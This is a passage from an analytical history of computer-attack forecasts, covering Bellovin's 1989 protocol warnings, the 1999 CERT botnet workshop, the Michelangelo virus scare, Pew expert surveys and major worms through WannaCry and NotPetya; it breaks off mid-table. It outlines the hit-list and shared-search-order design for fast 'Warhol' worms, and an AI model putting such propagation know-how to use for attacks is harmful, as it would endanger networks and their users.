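| False "redirect" messages to change a computer's routes | "Never been very real" | None seen |
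| Abuse of identity servers, remote start-up and network-management tools | No attacks reported | None seen |

Most of Bellovin's 1989 predictions came true, which is impressive, but a prediction counted as true if somebody did what it described even once in 15 years. Bellovin gave no dates or probabilities, and he judged the results himself.

The delays had little to do with how hard the attacks were. In his 1989 paper, Bellovin called abuse of routing "probably the simplest protocol-based attack available". Routers, the machines that pass traffic between networks, send each other lists of the addresses they can reach, and they mostly accept the lists they receive. Yet for years Bellovin said that routing attacks were the only ones in the paper that nobody had seen in the wild.

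Accidents had shown that false route announcements could disrupt traffic. One internet provider mistakenly announced that it had the best routes to most of the internet, and the confusion lasted more than four hours after the provider switched off the router. By 2004 spammers were making false announcements on purpose. They claimed a block of addresses, sent their junk mail and withdrew the claim before anyone could trace them. The attack probably came so late because few people before the spammers had much to gain from it.

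Bellovin is generous to himself when he writes that he anticipated the denial-of-service attacks of 1996 "without explicitly stating it". His 1989 paper describes flooding a machine with connection requests as a way to silence it while impersonating it. The 1996 attackers' goal was to put their victims out of action, and in September they disrupted Panix, a New York internet provider, for days. A grader who had never heard of those attacks would probably have given the 1989 passage half a point. The paper did describe other attacks whose only purpose was denial of service, such as sending false error messages, and those became less common once computers started treating such messages as advisory.

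### What the list got wrong and left out

Bellovin was better at predicting attacks than at judging defences. He recommended a well-known method for computers to prove their identity, but in 1996 another researcher found a flaw in it. He praised a system that protected domain name answers in transit, but later saw that it did not show that the answers were true. He also thought the extra computation needed for unpredictable connection numbers would not matter, but it later mattered a lot on very busy web servers.

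Bellovin also missed an easier version of his main attack. Berkeley's software looked up the name that went with an address and decided whether to trust that name. Whoever controlled the address also controlled the name that came back, so an attacker, he writes, "simply needs to lie".

Bellovin knew in 1989 that some computers running an older system, TOPS-20, would give anyone who asked the numbers of their active connections, so an attacker didn't have to guess. He kept this out of the paper for fear of pointing attackers at targets. The programmers who reconstructed the Morris worm's code had faced a similar choice a few months earlier. The MIT group published a detailed description of how the worm worked but kept the code private. Eichin and Rochlis explain that writing a new worm from a description took real knowledge, while adding a destructive line or two to working code took very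 little.

Both decisions seem reasonable, but they make the historical record harder to use. The published warnings understate what experts knew, and nobody can check the accuracy of warnings that stayed private. Secret forecasts could also be wrong. Bellovin had heard that analysts doing classified work had studied attacks like the forged connection and decided that they weren't feasible.

The attacker in Bellovin's 1989 paper has more or less complete control of one machine on the internet and no stated purpose. That assumption is good for finding flaws, but it doesn't help predict which ones people will choose to exploit. Bellovin had written that email was "quite vulnerable to misuse" because anyone could fake a message, but he admits in the slides for a 2004 talk, *TCP/IP Security Holes*, that he did not predict spam or phishing (messages that impersonate a bank or other company to steal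 passwords).

Thinking about what spammers and fraudsters wanted would also have shown the limits of Bellovin's remedy. Proof of a sender's identity doesn't stop spam, because a spammer can register an address and send mail from it under its real name. The first phishing message Bellovin knew of really did come from the address it showed, which was at paypa1.com, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l.

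By 2004 most break-ins relied on buggy code or weak passwords. Bellovin's 1989 paper had excluded buggy code and covered passwords only briefly. He reasoned that attackers had little need for sophisticated methods while the easy ones worked so well. A reader who had used the paper's list to decide where to spend money would have protected against real attacks, but not the most common ones.

### Two months' warning

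In 1999 attackers found a way to make floods of traffic much larger. An attacker broke into many computers and installed a hidden program on each. A few of these machines, called masters, passed the attacker's orders to the rest, which all sent traffic to one victim at once. People later called such a group of hijacked computers a botnet.

The tools developed quickly. Attackers moved from one program to a second in late August or early September, and a third was circulating by early October, according to *stacheldraht analysis*, a technical description of that third program. CERT invited 30 experts to discuss the problem in early November. On 18 November it warned publicly, in *Distributed Denial of Service Tools* (1999), that intruders were installing such programs.

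The CERT Coordination Center published the experts' findings on 7 December as *Results of the Distributed-Systems Intruder Tools Workshop* (1999). The experts expected unsophisticated attackers to be able to use computers across large parts of the internet "in a relatively short time". Their reasons were that attackers shared and reused each other's code, the tools were getting easier to use, and a new tool typically went from trial version to active use in a few months. They advised managers to plan for lost revenue, and gave the example of an online shop that could not receive orders because of a flood of traffic.

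In the week of 7 February 2000, hijacked computers flooded the websites of Yahoo, eBay, Amazon and CNN with traffic, making them unreachable for hours. The attacker, a 15-year-old from the Montreal area, pleaded guilty the following year.

This was probably the best forecast of misuse since the ARPANET began. The experts correctly predicted the method, the low level of skill, a type of victim and the approximate timing. They did not give a probability, and their warning that victims might lose their connections for days or even weeks was too pessimistic for these attacks.

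The experts also had an easier job than Ware or Anderson, because they had to look only a few months ahead and the tools already existed. Attackers had installed the tools at several hundred sites, and one flood had cut off a major university for several days. Like Metcalfe in 1973, the experts were partly describing what had already happened.

The warning still didn't prevent the attacks. The CERT Coordination Center acknowledged that a company could do "essentially nothing" to avoid becoming a victim, because its safety depended on how well other people protected their computers. The owners of those computers had much less to lose. Most of the hijacked machines had well-known flaws. The workshop's advice to system administrators began with steps to take within 30 days, a deadline that passed a month before the attack on Yahoo.

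## Public alarms and expert surveys, 1990 to 2014

The experts at the CERT workshop were writing for people who ran computers. The best-known early forecast for the general public had come in 1992. It concerned a virus called Michelangelo and was too high by a factor of several hundred. A virus, unlike a worm, attaches itself to a program or disk and spreads when people pass it on.

### Michelangelo

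The Michelangelo virus infected the part of a disk that a PC reads when it starts up. If the owner started an infected PC on 6 March, the virus overwrote parts of the hard disk and made everything on it inaccessible. White, Kephart and Chess of IBM report in *Computer Viruses* (1995) that one of the first people to analyse the virus noticed that 6 March was the artist's birthday.

The alarm over the Michelangelo virus began in January 1992, when news agencies reported that the computer maker Leading Edge had shipped up to 500 infected machines. *Michelangelo fiasco* (Rosenberger, 1992) records the coverage day by day. In late January John McAfee, whose company sold more antivirus software than any other, said that about 6,000 sites had reported the virus in the previous year. Two weeks later he estimated that five million computers were infected worldwide. On 3 March Klaus Brunnstein, a virus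 expert at Hamburg University, said that the virus was on a quarter of American PCs, or about 15 million machines.

On the day the Michelangelo virus was set to trigger, McAfee estimated that it had hit at least 10,000 computers. Computer Knowledge's *1992 Michelangelo* puts the number at 5,000 to 10,000. AT&T, which had about 250,000 PCs, lost data on two of them. A student project at Stanford University (2000) gives McAfee's forecast as a range from 50,000 to 5 million. If 5,000 to 10,000 is roughly right, the top of that range, which news reports mostly used, was 500 to 1,000 times too high, and the bottom was five to ten times too high.

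Some of the gap comes from comparing infected computers with damaged ones, because an infected PC that stayed off on 6 March was not damaged. McAfee also argued that damage was low partly because so many people had taken precautions, in which case the forecast helped prevent the damage it predicted.

IBM's records are a good test of that argument. White and his co-authors had been tracking virus incidents on several hundred thousand PCs, and in the two weeks before 6 March reports reached a record because so many people were checking their machines. Stoned, the most common virus of the time, turned up about three times as often as Michelangelo, so Michelangelo was fairly rare even before people removed it. They had estimated that ordinary hardware failures would ruin about as many hard disks that day as the virus would. The precautions probably saved some people's data, but they can't explain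 the difference between millions and 10,000.

Many of the frightening numbers came from companies that sold antivirus software. Several of them had record sales, and *The Real Virus Problem* (Bates, 1993) reports that the public distrusted the industry's figures afterward. But a forecaster's financial interest was a poor guide to accuracy. Peter Tippett, chairman of the antivirus company Certus, told the Associated Press two days beforehand that people were more likely to spill coffee on their keyboards than to catch Michelangelo. IBM also made antivirus software. Brunnstein, who gave the highest estimate, worked at a university.

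### Forecasts of exponential growth

Tippett's forecasts had been much more alarming a year earlier. At a news conference in early 1991, he predicted that by the end of the year most companies with 400 or more PCs would have a virus attack every month. In his survey of 150 large organisations, 26% had an attack that January. Computer Underground Digest's *Estimates on virus activity* (1991) reprinted the Associated Press story, in which Tippett argued that computer viruses multiply exponentially, as biological ones do. IBM replied that people shared software less widely than he assumed. Tech Monitor reported another Tippett forecast, that viruses would "directly or indirectly" affect up to 8 million PCs within two years. That forecast is harder to check because almost anything could count as an indirect effect.

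The monthly-attack forecast is unusually easy to check because it specified the victims, the frequency and the date. For *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?*, IBM researchers Kephart and White logged each incident as it happened among a large, fixed group of business users. About one PC in 1,000 caught a virus from outside during the last quarter of 1991. At that rate, a company with 400 PCs would have had an incident every seven or eight months, and a company would have needed about 3,000 PCs to have one a month. The companies in IBM's sample had better defences than most, so Tippett may have been off by less than these figures suggest.

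Kephart and White also used their own data to show how such forecasts go wrong. An exponential curve that doubled every 4.7 months fitted the first three quarters of 1990 very well. Extended for another 15 months, the curve predicted a ninefold increase in incidents (2^(15/4.7) ≈ 9), but the increase was only 2.5-fold. A straight line would have predicted the increase considerably better. The doubling time, which would be constant if growth were exponential, kept getting longer. An earlier Certus survey had put it at 1.8 months, and by 1991 IBM's data gave 12 months. Alan Solomon, another virus researcher, complained in *Epidemiology and Computer Viruses* that people were drawing exponential curves from just two points, one of them an arbitrary date when a single copy of a single virus supposedly existed.

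According to the IBM group, a virus's spread depends on how often an infected PC infects another and how often someone finds and removes an infection. The virus dies out if removal is faster, but if infection is faster, it can spread until the number of infected PCs levels off. It spreads slowly when people mostly swap disks with the same few colleagues, because many of the PCs it reaches already have it. By 1995, well-prepared organisations were still having about one incident per 1,000 PCs each quarter, and fewer than 10% of the thousands of known viruses had ever caused an incident in IBM's sample.

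Viruses were still a common nuisance. Bates describes a survey of British computer programmers, run without the antivirus companies, in which 46% of the 521 respondents reported having had a virus. Nine viruses accounted for 80% of the cases in which respondents could identify the virus.

Journalists also made the virus problem look far worse by misreading surveys. The market research company Dataquest found that 63% of organisations had encountered a virus. The New York Times reported this as 63% of 600,000 PC users, and Kephart and White estimated that this kind of mistake exaggerated the problem by a factor of about 1,000. The share of organisations affected depends heavily on their size. From Dataquest's data for 1990, Kephart and White calculated a rate of 0.42 incidents per 1,000 PCs a year. At that rate, a company with 100 PCs has a 4% chance of at least one incident in a year, while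 a company with 10,000 has a 98.5% chance.

IBM's forecasts were better than the industry's. In 1994 the group predicted that viruses like Michelangelo, which infect the start-up part of a disk, would become more common, while viruses that infect program files would decline. Viruses in program files often stopped Windows from working, so users quickly removed them. The prediction came true within a year. In 1995 the group added that the internet could make the virus problem substantially worse over time. That was also right, but the group's discussion of future trends did not mention macro viruses, which travel inside ordinary documents and soon became a major problem. Zenkin (2000) found that 1999 had more reported incidents than any earlier year, even after excluding one virus whose count looked false.

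### SATAN

In April 1995 two security specialists, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema, put a program called SATAN on the internet for anyone to download. It scanned the computers on a network and listed the well-known weaknesses it found. Critics warned beforehand that it would let unskilled intruders find targets in bulk, and some compared releasing it to handing out guns.

The wave of break-ins did not come. Incidents reported to CERT rose only from 2,340 in 1994 to 2,412 in 1995, after nearly doubling the year before. Many break-ins went unreported, so a modest effect is possible, but a disaster would probably have shown up in these figures.

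Intruders could use SATAN, as its critics warned, but similar scanners were already available, so it gave capable attackers little uplift. Unskilled intruders still had to work out how to exploit the weaknesses it listed. Administrators knew the release date in advance and could scan their own networks with the same program. It is hard to say how much each of these factors helped.

### Crime and war in the early 1990s

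Elon University has a database of more than 4,000 predictions about the internet made from 1990 to 1995. In most of the predictions about attacks, the forecaster expected them to happen. The university says the people who played down the danger tended to oppose government regulation. Their reassuring forecasts could therefore have been as self-interested as the alarming ones.

In 1995, Eric Schmidt, then chief technical officer of the computer company Sun Microsystems, gave one of the better warnings. He expected viruses to be an "extraordinarily serious problem" over the next few years if nearly all PCs went online within two or three. A criminal with a gun might attack one person, he said, but "with a computer network, I can attack a million people at a time," which he compared to an atomic bomb.

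Schmidt was right about the mechanism, and he was one of the few to state the condition his forecast depended on. His timing was a little early, as the first email viruses to spread worldwide within days came in 1999 and 2000. The atomic bomb was a bad comparison, because when a virus reaches a million people, usually each of them loses some time or data and nobody dies.

Other alarms in Elon University's database were less accurate. Congressman Rick Boucher warned in 1994 that the internet's value would be "sharply curtailed" if people could not trust it with medical records and financial information. Thieves later stole a great deal of such information, but people kept using the internet. In 1995, authorities were especially worried that a hacker might get into the Federal Reserve's system for transferring money between banks. No known attack has done the kind of damage they feared. FBI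 agent William Tafoya predicted that police would soon be unable to keep up with criminals. His prediction looks accurate for online fraud, although he did not say which crimes he meant.

Reassuring forecasts could also be wrong. In a 1990 newspaper report preserved by Elon University, Stanley Kurzban of IBM said that viruses and worms were unlikely to overwhelm anyone and that "we are likely to get them under control eventually". The first prediction was good for the next few years, and the second can't strictly be wrong because it had no deadline. However, much larger outbreaks came in the following decade. The headline's prediction that computers would be made virus-proof was wrong.

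### "Electronic Pearl Harbor"

The most durable phrase of the period was "electronic Pearl Harbor", which compared a future computer attack to Japan's surprise attack on the US fleet in 1941. *Winn Schwartau*, a short biography in the Journal of Information Warfare, credits the security writer with coining it in testimony to Congress in 1991. Elon University records that Ronald Gove of the defence contractor SAIC used it in 1995, when he told Computerworld that a PC, a modem, "a little skill and a lot of patience" were enough to do a lot of damage. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Warfare in the Information Age*, Senator Sam Nunn speculated about an electronic Pearl Harbor at a June 1996 hearing, where he asked the director of the CIA about attacks by foreign governments.

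Gove and Nunn used the same phrase for different forecasts. Gove was describing what a patient individual could do, while Nunn was asking about states. The phrase also gave no date or amount of damage. In 2013 a news executive wrote that US officials were still warning of a "Cyber Pearl Harbor". The editor of MIT Technology Review thought Stuxnet, a worm that damaged equipment in Iran's nuclear programme, had already been one.

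By 2000 terrorists were prominent in these forecasts. StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* (2000) describes a G8 meeting in Paris on cybercrime and cyberterrorism. One analyst ranked cyberattacks as the third-largest threat to developed countries, behind nuclear weapons and chemical or biological terrorism. Others replied that real bombs still did far more damage, though they accepted that the worst computer attacks were yet to come.

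Sceptics also attacked the quality of the evidence. *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, found that an article published by the FBI had repeated April Fools' jokes from a computer magazine as fact. An earlier, longer version of the article, presented at an academic conference in 1996, reported that hackers had redirected White House telephone calls to "Marcel Marceau University, a miming institute".

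David Clark, the former internet architect, made their best argument in 2013 or early 2014. He wrote that the states able to launch a hugely damaging attack lacked the motive, while terrorists might have the motive but lacked the skill and had easier ways to do the same damage. Motive also explains why Gove's list of equipment was a poor basis for a forecast, since many people had a PC, a modem and patience but hardly any of them wanted to wreck a country.

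The sceptics have so far been right about cyberterrorism, meaning terrorists' use of computers to kill people or cripple a country. But their record is weaker evidence than it looks. An anonymous expert pointed out in 2004 that although predictions of a huge cyberattack had failed for years, so had predictions of huge terrorist attacks before September 2001. Some sceptics also overstated their case. Karl Fogel, a software consultant, argued in the 2013–14 survey that no cyberattack had yet had major physical consequences, although Stuxnet had by then helped to destroy as many as a fifth of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium.

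### The 2004 survey

In September 2004 the Pew Internet Project emailed a list of technology experts, asking them to fill in a questionnaire and pass it on. Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet I* is based on answers from 1,286 people, received by 1 November. One statement in the questionnaire was that at least one "devastating attack" would occur in the next ten years on "the networked information infrastructure or the country's power grid". Of the respondents, 66% agreed, 11% disagreed, 7% challenged the statement, and 16% did not answer.

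The statement set a clear deadline but left the meaning of "devastating" unclear. Elon University's *The 2004 Survey* prints many of the comments. Simson Garfinkel, a writer on computer security, counted roughly one devastating attack every 6 to 12 months and asked whether the statement meant an attack that killed people. Reid Ashe, a media executive, thought a devastating attack had already happened several times. The science writer Fred Hapgood thought one would not happen if "devastating" meant something like a day without the internet. Bob Metcalfe, whose 1973 memo had warned about break-ins on the ARPANET, expected "many such attacks".

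The vagueness was partly deliberate, as Elon University explains that it wrote the statements in a "many-layered" way to stimulate discussion. That was a reasonable way to start a discussion, but it made the statements bad forecasts. The wording did not require a cyberattack, so blowing up power stations would have counted.

On the most natural reading, the prediction was false. A "devastating" attack should mean something worse than the worms and floods of traffic that were already common in 2004, since those would not have needed predicting. Pew's 2014 list of the decade's notable attacks included assaults on Georgian government websites in 2008, Stuxnet, and the theft of data on 76 million households from JPMorgan Chase. None of them shut down the US power grid or a large part of the internet. Stuxnet was the most destructive, but it hit centrifuges in Iran, not a power grid or an information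 network.

### The 2025 question

Pew and Elon asked again between November 2013 and January 2014, with a better question. They asked whether, by 2025, a major cyberattack would "have caused widespread harm to a nation's security and capacity to defend itself". Pew Research Center's *Cyber Attacks Likely to Increase* (2014) defines widespread harm as "significant loss of life" or losses from damage or theft "at the levels of tens of billions of dollars". Of the 1,642 people who answered, 61% said yes and 39% said no.

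The most expensive candidate is NotPetya, the 2017 worm. Halstead and Righetti estimate that it cost about $10 billion, which is less than "tens of billions". The losses were also spread over many countries, while the question asked about harm to one. No known cyberattack has killed enough people to qualify. This question therefore also resolves as no, though much less clearly than the first, because a cost estimate two or three times higher would have put the answer in doubt.

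The table shows how much both answers depend on what the words mean.

| Survey | Possible reading | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | An attack that is very costly for the organisations it hits | Yes, and already true in 2004 |
| 2004 | An attack that shuts down much of the internet or the US power grid for days | No |
| 2013–14 | One attack that costs one country at least $20 billion | No |
| 2013–14 | One attack that costs the whole world about $10 billion | Yes, probably, because of NotPetya |
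| 2013–14 | All thefts by hackers added together | Yes, and perhaps already true in 2013 |

Some respondents did use the last of these readings. Christian Huitema, an engineer at Microsoft, argued that hackers were already stealing trade secrets worth tens of billions of dollars. Bill Woodcock, who ran the internet infrastructure group Packet Clearing House, took the other side because he separated direct losses from indirect ones, which the question didn't do. He thought indirect and intangible losses from a large attack might easily exceed tens of billions, but he did not expect direct losses to.

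### Why 61% agreeing is not a 61% chance

The 61% in the second survey is the share of experts who expected a major attack, not the probability of one, and it gives little information about how likely each expert thought the attack was. If each expert answered with the outcome they thought likelier, a shared estimate of 55% would have produced 100% yes answers, and a shared estimate of 45% would have produced none.

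If people said yes only when they thought the chance was above 50%, then 61% saying yes is compatible with an average forecast anywhere between about 31% and 81%. The average would be lowest if everyone who said yes was barely above 50% and everyone who said no was at zero, which gives 0.61 × 50%, or about 31%. It would be highest if everyone who said yes was certain and everyone who said no was just under 50%, which gives 61% + 0.39 × 50%, or about 81%.

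Even that range assumes that yes meant "more likely than not", and the comments show it often didn't. Dave Kissoondoyal, a chief executive, answered yes but wrote, "I would not say that a major cyber attack will have caused widespread harm", only that the risks would be there. Justin Reich, a fellow at Harvard, answered yes but argued that fear of retaliation would probably keep preventing such an attack, as it had prevented nuclear war. Tim Bray, a software developer, answered no, though he was sure that criminals would carry out devastating attacks on companies, sectors "and perhaps whole economies".

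The percentage also depends on who answers and how the surveyors count them. In the 2004 survey, dropping those who challenged the statement or skipped it raises agreement from 66% to 86%. For the later survey, Pew Research Center's *Cyber Attacks Likely to Increase* (2014) reports that more than 12,000 people were invited and that the results apply only to those who chose to reply. A third of respondents gave their main interest in the internet as "other". Many of the 1,642 respondents had presumably read the same news about Stuxnet, so their answers were much weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments would have been.

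If the two percentages had been probabilities, their Brier scores would have been 0.44 and 0.37, both worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Those scores would not have proved the experts badly wrong, because two independent events with chances of 66% and 61% both fail to happen about 13% of the time (0.34 × 0.39).

The later survey asked for a yes or no, so its counts didn't show how likely respondents thought the event was. Clark answered no and wrote that the odds were "not zero, only low". Someone who thought the chance was 45% would also have answered no, and Pew would have counted the two answers as the same.

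## Who launched the worms of 1999 to 2017, and why

The 2004 and 2013–14 surveys covered whether a huge attack would happen, but not who would launch it or why. The best evidence on those questions comes from worms. Halstead and Righetti studied who released 17 major worms between 1999 and 2017, and why. Until 2004, most attackers seem to have been individuals who wanted to show off or cause trouble. Criminals then used worms to make money, and governments released the last two.

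The list of worms comes from the researcher Tom Johansmeyer. He searched for attacks since 1998 that hit a significant number of companies and, according to at least one public source, caused more than $800 million in damage. Only four of the 17 worms damaged data on the computers they infected. Most of the others did harm by clogging networks or websites with traffic.

### Showing off and settling scores

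The Melissa worm of 1999 spread by email to about 100,000 computers. It did nothing except send more email, but this overwhelmed networks. Its author said the damage was an accident. Halstead and Righetti don't know whether to believe this.

ILOVEYOU infected about 50 million computers within ten days in 2000. It arrived as an email attachment that, when opened, permanently corrupted the recipient's documents and sent their passwords to the worm's author. According to *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), a student designed it and proposed it as a thesis project before releasing it. He apparently wanted to prove his skill as a hacker, although collecting passwords suggests he may also have had a practical aim. By one estimate, the worm took about two weeks to write.

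The Sasser worm of 2004 infected computers through a flaw in Windows, without anyone having to open anything. It infected between 500,000 and a million computers and caused so much traffic that many companies shut down their systems. Its author gained nothing obvious from it, and the authorities suspected that the worm was another attempt to prove skill.

Part of the reason money wasn't a motive in these cases is probably that it was hard to make. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, recalls that amateurs went after laughs or bragging rights at a time when "there were no easy paths to monetize intrusions". Healey dealt with several of the worms while working at an investment bank.

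Some early attackers targeted enemies. Code Red, in July 2001, defaced websites with the words "Hacked by Chinese!" and tried to flood the White House's site. Someone may have launched it from a Chinese university, but nobody has identified the author. A group called the Indian Snakes released Yaha to attack Pakistani websites after Pakistani hackers defaced Indian ones.

The evidence that individuals released most of the early worms is weaker than it seems. Halstead and Righetti attribute only Melissa, ILOVEYOU and Sasser to individuals with no uncertainty marked. They list individuals as the probable source of five more, and they don't know what kind of attacker was responsible for another four.

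### The fifteen-minute worm

Code Red infected more than 359,000 computers in a day, and researchers soon worked out how a worm could spread much faster. Nicholas Weaver, a graduate student at Berkeley, argued that a better-designed worm could reach every vulnerable machine in the world in about 15 minutes, as Science News reported in 2001. He called it a Warhol worm, after Andy Warhol's remark about everyone getting 15 minutes of fame. On 16 August, Stuart Staniford, who ran the security company Silicon Defense, announced a design in *Flash Worms* (2001) that would need less than 30 seconds. He suggested that readers should be worried about "the next year or two", which is vague, though few forecasters of the time gave any date.

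Other security specialists were unconvinced. Dyson (2001), in *What, Me Worry About Warhol Worms?*, pointed out that many internet addresses have no computer behind them, or one that doesn't reply, so a worm would waste time waiting for answers. Robert Graham, whose comment appears in *Flash Worms and congestion* (Staniford, 2001), thought the argument itself gave people a reason to write worms. Graham reasoned that scientists believe only experiments, so anyone who wants to prove that a worm can take down the internet in 30 seconds has to release one.

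The full analysis came a year later. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, started from an equation that also describes epidemics:

da/dt = K·a·(1 − a)

Here *a* is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and *K* is the number of new victims each infected machine finds per hour at the start. Growth is slow while there are few copies, then fast, then slow again once most of the vulnerable machines are infected. The equation fitted Code Red well with a *K* of about 1.8. Infecting the first 10,000 or so machines took most of the time, so an attacker who wanted to spread a worm quickly had to speed up that early stage.

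Their Warhol worm combined two ideas:

- **A hit list.** Before the release, the attacker collects the addresses of 10,000 to 50,000 machines that are probably vulnerable. Each time the worm infects one, it hands over half of its remaining list to the new copy.
- **A shared order of search.** All copies work through the same shuffled sequence of addresses from different starting points. A copy that meets an infected machine jumps to a new place, because another copy is already working on that stretch.

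In a simulation with 300,000 vulnerable machines, a worm that tried 100 random addresses a second took a little under an hour to spread. Adding the two ideas cut this to about 15 minutes. The 30-second version started with a list of nearly every target and split it ten ways at each step, enough to reach three million servers in seven steps.

Staniford and his co-authors feared that an attacker could take control of a million or more computers. They wrote that the damage could matter "in warfare between nations or in the service of terrorism".

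On 25 January 2003, 17 months after Staniford's warning, someone released the Slammer worm. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that in its first minute the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, compared with every 37 minutes for Code Red. Within ten minutes it had infected more than 90% of the machines it could. The prediction about speed was therefore right, and on time. (All three forecasters helped to write the analysis, but their data came from several independent networks.)

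They were wrong about how it would happen. Slammer picked addresses at random, using a random number generator with two programming mistakes, rather than following a hit list or a shared search order. It was fast because the whole program was only 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet, the unit in which computers send data. That packet could infect a machine without any reply. Code Red had to wait for each address to answer, as Dyson had said a worm would, whereas one computer infected with Slammer tried 26,000 addresses a second. Weaver and colleagues describe this speed as an inadvertent side effect of the design.

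Slammer carried no code meant to do damage, but its traffic led to cancelled flights and failed cash machines, and it interfered with elections. Healey's bank cut itself off from the internet for a week and lost millions of dollars. Even so, the worm infected about 75,000 machines that the researchers could count, far short of a million, and Microsoft had offered a patch for the flaw six months earlier. Nobody knows who released Slammer or why, so it isn't evidence for or against the researchers' worries about war and terrorism.

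The next forecast was less accurate. Moore and colleagues concluded that people should consider fast worms "a standard tool in the arsenal of an attacker". Staniford, Moore and colleagues (2004) then strengthened the technical case in *The Top Speed of Flash Worms*, calculating that a worm could infect 95% of a million vulnerable machines in about half a second. But only four worms on Johansmeyer's list came after 2004, so fast worms can hardly have become standard. Extreme speed was probably never much use to most attackers, because it makes sure that everyone notices. That suits an attacker who wants attention, but not one who wants to keep using the infected computers.

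### Why the outbreaks stopped

Thirteen of the 17 worms appeared in the six years from 1999 to 2004, and the other four appeared between 2005 and 2017. Anyone who had extended the earlier rate would have predicted about 28 for the later period.

Ten of the 13 worms spread at least partly by email. In 2003 Microsoft introduced a mail filter that by 2004 was stopping more than 90% of unwanted messages. It also began releasing patches on a regular schedule in 2003, citing the worms as the reason. In 2004 it made automatic updates the default in Windows XP, and the share of users with up-to-date software rose from 5% to 90%. This mattered a great deal because many of the worms, including Slammer, exploited flaws that already had patches. A patch had been available for a month before Code Red and for a year before Klez, an email worm of 2001.

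Microsoft also stopped work on new Windows features for two months while it taught 8,500 employees to write more secure programs, according to Healey, who draws on a history by Scott Shapiro.

All this made worms harder to write. Halstead and Righetti cite an estimate by Calleja and colleagues (2018) that the average malicious program took about one person-month to develop in 2000 and ten in 2018. They think WannaCry and NotPetya, the two worms of 2017, each took at least a person-year of work at the skill level of a state agency, including work on the exploits. They conclude that unskilled attackers stopped writing worms because they no longer could.

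That is probably most of the explanation for individuals, but it doesn't work for criminal groups. The Russian Business Network, a criminal organisation, released the Storm worm in 2007 to build a botnet, and charged a fee for using it to flood the websites of anti-spam organisations and security companies. In 2008 a Ukrainian group released Conficker, which infected about ten million computers without their users doing anything. Some criminals could therefore still cause outbreaks three or four years after this had supposedly become too difficult.

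But the group behind Conficker never used its enormous botnet for a serious attack. The worm had spread further than the group intended, and so many security specialists around the world were watching it that it had become "too hot to use", a phrase Halstead and Righetti take from a 2019 article by Mark Bowden.

Other criminals face the same problem. Each extra infected computer might bring in a little more money, but a very large outbreak brings pressure from foreign governments. It may also infect computers in the attackers' own country, where the police might otherwise have left the attackers alone. Negotiating ransoms with thousands of small victims is also more work than negotiating with a few rich ones. Halstead and Righetti know of no criminal group that released a worm meant to infect and damage as many computers as possible.

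The effects of improved defences and changed motives are hard to separate because both came at about the same time. Healey dates what he calls the "rise of the professionals" to the mid-2000s, when Microsoft's changes took effect. The improved defences may have stopped some people who could otherwise have written another worm like Sasser, and others may have turned to something more profitable.

### The leaked exploits of 2017

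No worm on the list appeared for more than eight years after Conficker. Then two appeared within seven weeks, and both used an exploit called EternalBlue.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed EternalBlue by 2012 and spied with it for at least five years. It attacked a file-sharing feature of Windows, needed no action by the user, and gave the attacker complete control of the computer. About 400 million computers were vulnerable. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole EternalBlue and other NSA tools. The NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later, the group published EternalBlue for anyone to use.

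North Korea released WannaCry on 12 May. It encrypted files on about 230,000 computers and demanded payment to unlock them. Before encrypting anything, the program checked whether a certain nonsensical web address existed, and stopped if it did. Seven hours into the attack, a security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered the address, which ended most of the damage.

WannaCry failed as a way to make money. It collected only about $250,000, and its payment system had no way to match payments to victims. Halstead and Righetti put the damage at $1 billion to $4 billion, so victims lost between $4,000 and $16,000 for every dollar the attackers received. By comparison, North Korea had taken $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in a single targeted theft. Hutchins suspects, based on flaws in the code, that WannaCry got out before it was finished.

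Russia released NotPetya on 27 June 2017, during its conflict with Ukraine. The attackers got in through accounting software that 80% of Ukrainian companies used. The worm then spread only inside each organisation's network. It also collected passwords from the memory of infected machines, which let it reach computers that had the patch. It displayed a ransom note, probably to look like ordinary crime, but nobody could recover the files. About three-quarters of the roughly 670,000 infected computers were in Ukraine. The rest included machines at foreign companies with Ukrainian offices, such as the shipping company Maersk, and at many companies in Russia.

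Halstead and Righetti distinguish harm an attacker intends, harm the attacker foresees but doesn't aim for, and accidental harm. North Korea intended to raise money with WannaCry, and must have foreseen that locking so many files would harm the victims. Russia intended to hurt Ukraine with NotPetya, but presumably not Russian companies.

Most of NotPetya's damage may have been accidental. Crosignani and colleagues (2023), whose study Halstead and Righetti trust most, found that it cost eight companies outside Ukraine $1.8 billion and their customers another $7.3 billion. Ukraine's finance minister put the cost to Ukraine at 0.5% of GDP, or about $560 million. That figure is very rough, and scaling it up to the whole world gives a total of only $2.6 billion. By either estimate, though, most of the cost fell outside the country Russia was attacking. In 2016 there may have been nobody who wanted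 to do $10 billion of damage to the world economy, so a forecaster who looked for such a person could have missed the risk.

It isn't clear what the leak changed for the two governments. They may have been unable to make such an exploit themselves, which is more plausible for North Korea than for Russia. Or they may have been able to, but were saving their own exploits for spying. A published exploit would soon be useless, so they lost little by using it in a worm. In that case the leak increased their willingness to attack more than their capability.

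The leak also made EternalBlue available to hobbyists and criminals everywhere, and none of them released anything as damaging in the following two months. Halstead and Righetti take this as a sign that the rest of the work was still too hard for most of them to finish before people installed the patch. Someone wrote EternalRocks, a worm that used seven of the stolen NSA tools, compared with two in WannaCry. It did nothing destructive, and its author shut it down within weeks when journalists noticed. So at least one capable person outside the two attacks had the tools and chose not to do damage.

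### Counting the motives

Halstead and Righetti judge that about a quarter of the 17 attacks clearly had a financial motive and another 12% possibly did. About a quarter may have aimed at broad destruction. Another 12% clearly had narrower targets, and a further 12% may have. The attacker seems to have wanted to prove their skill in 12% of attacks, and the motive is unknown in about 30%. The shares add up to more than 100% because some attacks have two possible motives.

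Sorting their classifications by date shows a change.

| Period | Worms | Clearly for money | Possibly for money | Motive unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
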